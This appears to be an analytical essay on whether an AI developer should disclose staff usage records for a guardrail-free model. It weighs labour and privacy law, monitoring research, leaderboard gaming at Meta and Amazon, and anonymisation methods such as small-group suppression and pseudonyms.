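German employees have a collective say in workplace monitoring as well as individual rights. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act requires the works council's agreement before an employer introduces "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (Federal Ministry of Justice's English version). If the employer and the council disagree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints half of its members, a neutral chair casts the deciding vote if necessary, and the employer pays the committee's costs.

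According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, German courts apply the rule to any technology suitable for monitoring, even if that isn't its purpose. L&E Global's *The co-determination right of the works council* (2018) describes a ruling that applied it to an Excel sheet of attendance times. The rule would clearly cover a record of every employee's use of a model.

In January 2024, however, the Hamburg Labour Court found that an employer didn't need the works council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk of surveillance because staff used it voluntarily in a browser. The situation is nearly the opposite at a frontier developer, which runs the models and keeps the logs itself.

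A council could therefore insist that managers never use the record in appraisals, that it omit exact times, or that the company delete old entries. But courts regard the right as a defence against surveillance, so it is much more useful to a council that wants to limit a usage record than to one that wants to demand one. The right could even delay monitoring that would catch misuse of a model.

One agreement might serve both interests. The council does not represent most senior executives, so it could accept named entries for them and insist on anonymity for everyone else. The Act already lets a committee of the council inspect the payroll showing employees' gross pay, and it requires the council to follow data protection law when handling such sensitive information.

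### Names and consent in American law

American law has a well-known precedent for disclosing records without names. In 1971 ten employees of Detroit Edison, a power company, applied for six openings at a plant in Michigan. All ten scored too low on an aptitude test, and the company hired other people. Their union challenged the test and asked for the scores. The company provided the scores without names and offered to add the name of any employee who consented, but the union declined to ask the employees for consent.

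In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the company's condition, by six votes to three on this point. The majority thought it obvious that people are sensitive about information bearing on their basic competence. The company also had evidence that colleagues had harassed some low scorers, who then left. A federal appeals court later applied similar reasoning to the named scores of 22 postal workers. According to the law firm Hinshaw, the workers could still expect privacy even though their employer had warned them that it might disclose results in certain situations.

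A developer could follow this precedent by giving a union GPU-hours without names and asking each user for consent to be identified. The safety testers might well agree, but the two people in the chief executive's office, whom the union would want to ask about, would have good reason to refuse. The union could argue that GPU-hours are less sensitive than test scores, because heavy use of a model says little about anyone's ability. It could also question the company's motive. The Supreme Court noted that nobody had shown Detroit Edison's concern for privacy to be a pretext for frustrating the union. A developer that first raised privacy when somebody asked about the chief executive's office would be easier to accuse of using it as a pretext.

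California gives employees privacy rights whether or not they have a union. Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered the staff of larger businesses as well as their customers. These businesses must tell staff what personal information they collect and why, and collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Employees can ask for a copy of their data, correct it and in some cases have it deleted.

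An engineer in San Francisco could use this law to check their own usage record, but not to see anyone else's. An executive could ask the company to delete embarrassing entries. The company can refuse if it needs the entries for security, but it might not want to refuse its own chief executive. A rule that nobody may delete usage records before a fixed date would make it easier to refuse such requests.

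### How people behave when others can see their AI use

Being watched could make staff use AI less. Almog tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) with 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The freelancers categorised images, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answers. An evaluator's opinion would help decide who got better-paid work afterwards. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

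In Almog's experiment, workers switched to the AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of cases when the evaluator couldn't see how much they relied on it. When the evaluator could see, they switched in 26.2 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their good record didn't help. Their worry seems to have been justified, because when Almog rehired some of them to judge others, those workers penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

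If the eight safety testers cut their use by the same proportion, about 14 per cent, their 300 GPU-hours would fall to roughly 258, reducing the testing of a model that badly needs it. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured whether strangers took advice during a half-hour job. Testers may also worry that colleagues will misread an entry showing that they asked a model to plan an attack, and might run such tests less often as a result.

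At large technology companies, usage records can instead push staff to use more AI. An employee at Meta built an intranet leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens (fragments of text that models read and write) they used. It was unofficial and measured only quantity, but it is the nearest thing at a frontier developer to a usage record open to all staff. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Amazon also had a leaderboard, which it closed. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, including one who did so after management said they weren't using AI enough.

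Padding would make an open record less informative and more expensive. If each of the eight testers ran pointless jobs until they reached 100 GPU-hours, total use of the guardrail-free model would rise to 1,100 hours. The chief executive's office would then account for 22 per cent of the total instead of 40 per cent, and its average of 120 hours per person would no longer stand out.

Meta's leaderboard did let staff see a little about their leaders. Fortune (2026) reports that neither Mark Zuckerberg nor the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was among the 250 heaviest users. Fortune also reports that the leaderboard went down two days after the news broke, with a notice explaining that someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta said that the employee who built it had decided to take it down. A registry open to 3,000 people would also have to stay open after its first leak.

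Promises about how managers will use the numbers may not reassure employees. Amazon had told employees that their AI use wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several said they thought managers were watching it anyway. In a study by Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, 886 people responded to imagined workplaces with different monitoring systems. *Article published* (2025), a notice from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), reports that people felt more anxious about being evaluated and saw a greater invasion of privacy when managers had access to the data. People may react differently to a real system, but the result suggests that managers' access causes much of the harm. A company could bar line managers from the named records while letting representatives read them.

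Research on workplace monitoring in general offers little sign that it makes people work better. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 analysis that combined studies of more than 23,000 people. It found that monitoring had no correlation with performance and tended to increase stress. Workers who understood how and why their employer was monitoring them had a greater sense of fairness. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 434 Upwork workers. Monitoring made no difference to performance on average, but output fell when the researchers introduced or removed it without giving a reason based on the worker's performance.

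Removing controls can even help. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, persuaded a large German bakery chain to drop two unpopular checklists in a random half of its stores. Sales rose, fewer store managers left, and measurable problems did not increase. But staff and managers had said those checklists were time-consuming and of little value, and a usage record that software fills in automatically takes much less time.

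Some studies suggest that monitoring makes employees behave worse. Fortune (2022) describes research in which monitored employees felt less responsible for their behaviour and were more likely to act immorally. A related survey of 100 employees found that monitored workers more often took unapproved breaks or damaged property. The survey is weak evidence, since employers may monitor people more closely where they already misbehave.

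The same research also bears on whether a registry would deter a leader. People get used to monitoring, and a 2025 review found growing evidence that even police body cameras don't change behaviour much in the long run. However, a 2020 study found that electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their legal hours, although they crashed more often. Monitoring may therefore deter the specific breach it measures while causing other problems. An executive who knows that colleagues can see GPU-hours may use fewer, or may ask an assistant on another team to run the jobs.

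### When small groups disappear

Statistical agencies often hide the figures for small groups so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. A company might do the same with its usage records and hide any group of fewer than five people. Colleagues would then see the following for the guardrail-free model:

| Group | Full record | With groups under five hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testers | 8 people, 300 GPU-hours | 8 people, 300 GPU-hours |
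| Security engineers | 4 people, 60 GPU-hours | Hidden |
| Chief executive's office | 2 people, 240 GPU-hours | Hidden |
| Total | 14 people, 600 GPU-hours | 14 people, 600 GPU-hours |

The rule removes the chief executive's office, the group the record is meant to expose. It would also remove most other groups with exclusive access.

Readers can still work out from the totals that the two hidden teams have six members (14 minus 8), who used 300 GPU-hours between them (600 minus 300). They averaged 50 hours each, a third more than the testers' 37.5. A reader who knows which teams have access might find this slightly odd, but couldn't tell whether the chief executive's office had used all 300 hours or none.

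The four security engineers could work out exactly how much the chief executive's office used by subtracting their own 60 hours from the group's 300, which leaves 240. Other staff could estimate the figure by comparing months. Suppose the hidden group had four people and 60 hours in April, then six people and 300 hours in May. If the engineers' use stayed about the same, the two newcomers must account for roughly 240 hours.

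With a threshold of three, the security engineers' 60 hours would appear, and anyone could subtract 300 and 60 from the total of 600 to find the remaining group's 240 hours. Statisticians prevent this by hiding a second group or the total as well. If the company hid both small groups and the total, readers would learn only that eight testers had used 300 hours.

A leader could also exploit the rule by moving the two users into a new "safety and strategy" group with the eight testers. The ten people would have 540 hours in total, or 54 each. The group would be large enough to appear in the record, but its average would reveal little about the two users' hours.

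The company could make an exception for any group that accounts for more than a quarter of a restricted model's use, whatever its size. The chief executive's 40 per cent would then appear. Readers could again work out the security engineers' figure by subtraction, but revealing that the four engineers used 60 hours between them would do them little harm. But an executive could avoid disclosure by staying just below a quarter, so it would be safer to make the exception for the executive office.

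### Names, pseudonyms, delays and withheld logs

Naming only senior staff would fit the purpose of the record, since they have the most power over the company. Everyone else would appear as part of a team. A junior tester's hours would then not be compared with the chief executive's, and an executive's work is easier to justify showing to other staff. But a senior person could ask a junior one to run the jobs, and the two users in the example may be assistants with no senior title. The rule should therefore also cover anyone who works directly for an executive and any agent acting on an executive's behalf. Even then, staff would lose most of the chance to spot a junior insider who was stealing secrets or working for a foreign government.

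Pseudonyms would let staff see patterns of use without seeing names. The record might show that User 11 and User 14 had each used 120 hours, and any colleague could ask a representative to find out who they were. Pseudonyms would hide little in a group of 14, because colleagues know who was on holiday and can recognise and rule out their own entries. Under European law, the entries would generally still be personal data, at least in the hands of anyone who could look up the names.

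Pseudonyms would also make the scheme depend on the representatives who can lift them. Requiring a majority to lift a pseudonym would make it easier for management to block an inquiry, but if any representative could do it alone, a nosy one could look up a rival. One solution is to let each representative act alone but record every pseudonym they lift, for an outside auditor to review. The company could tell an ordinary employee a month later that someone had looked them up, but telling an executive would need more care because it could warn them of an investigation.

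Delayed publication would protect confidential projects and make it harder for managers to watch people day by day, but it would lose much of the early warning. If the company publishes each month's record three months after the month ends, and the chief executive's office starts using the guardrail-free model on 1 January, the first entry appears at the end of April, after about 960 GPU-hours of use. A delay also doesn't protect someone whose illness is still visible in the record a year later. Publishing monthly totals promptly, without times of day, would do more to keep working hours private. Staff would no longer see a sudden burst of activity at night, but monitoring software could still look for one.

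Withholding conversation logs would keep the most private part of the records from colleagues, and it is the measure the *Bărbulescu* ruling most strongly supports. Colleagues would still see that two people had used the model for 240 hours, but they could not check the stated purpose against the logs.

Once a representative had raised a specific question about the usage record, the company could let an auditor read a limited set of logs, such as one user's conversations with one restricted model over one month. The auditor could remove anything personal and report only whether the conversations matched the stated purpose. This would expose much less than letting colleagues browse the logs. But it would miss a plot that used few GPU-hours and had a plausible stated purpose, since no one would have a reason to ask about it.
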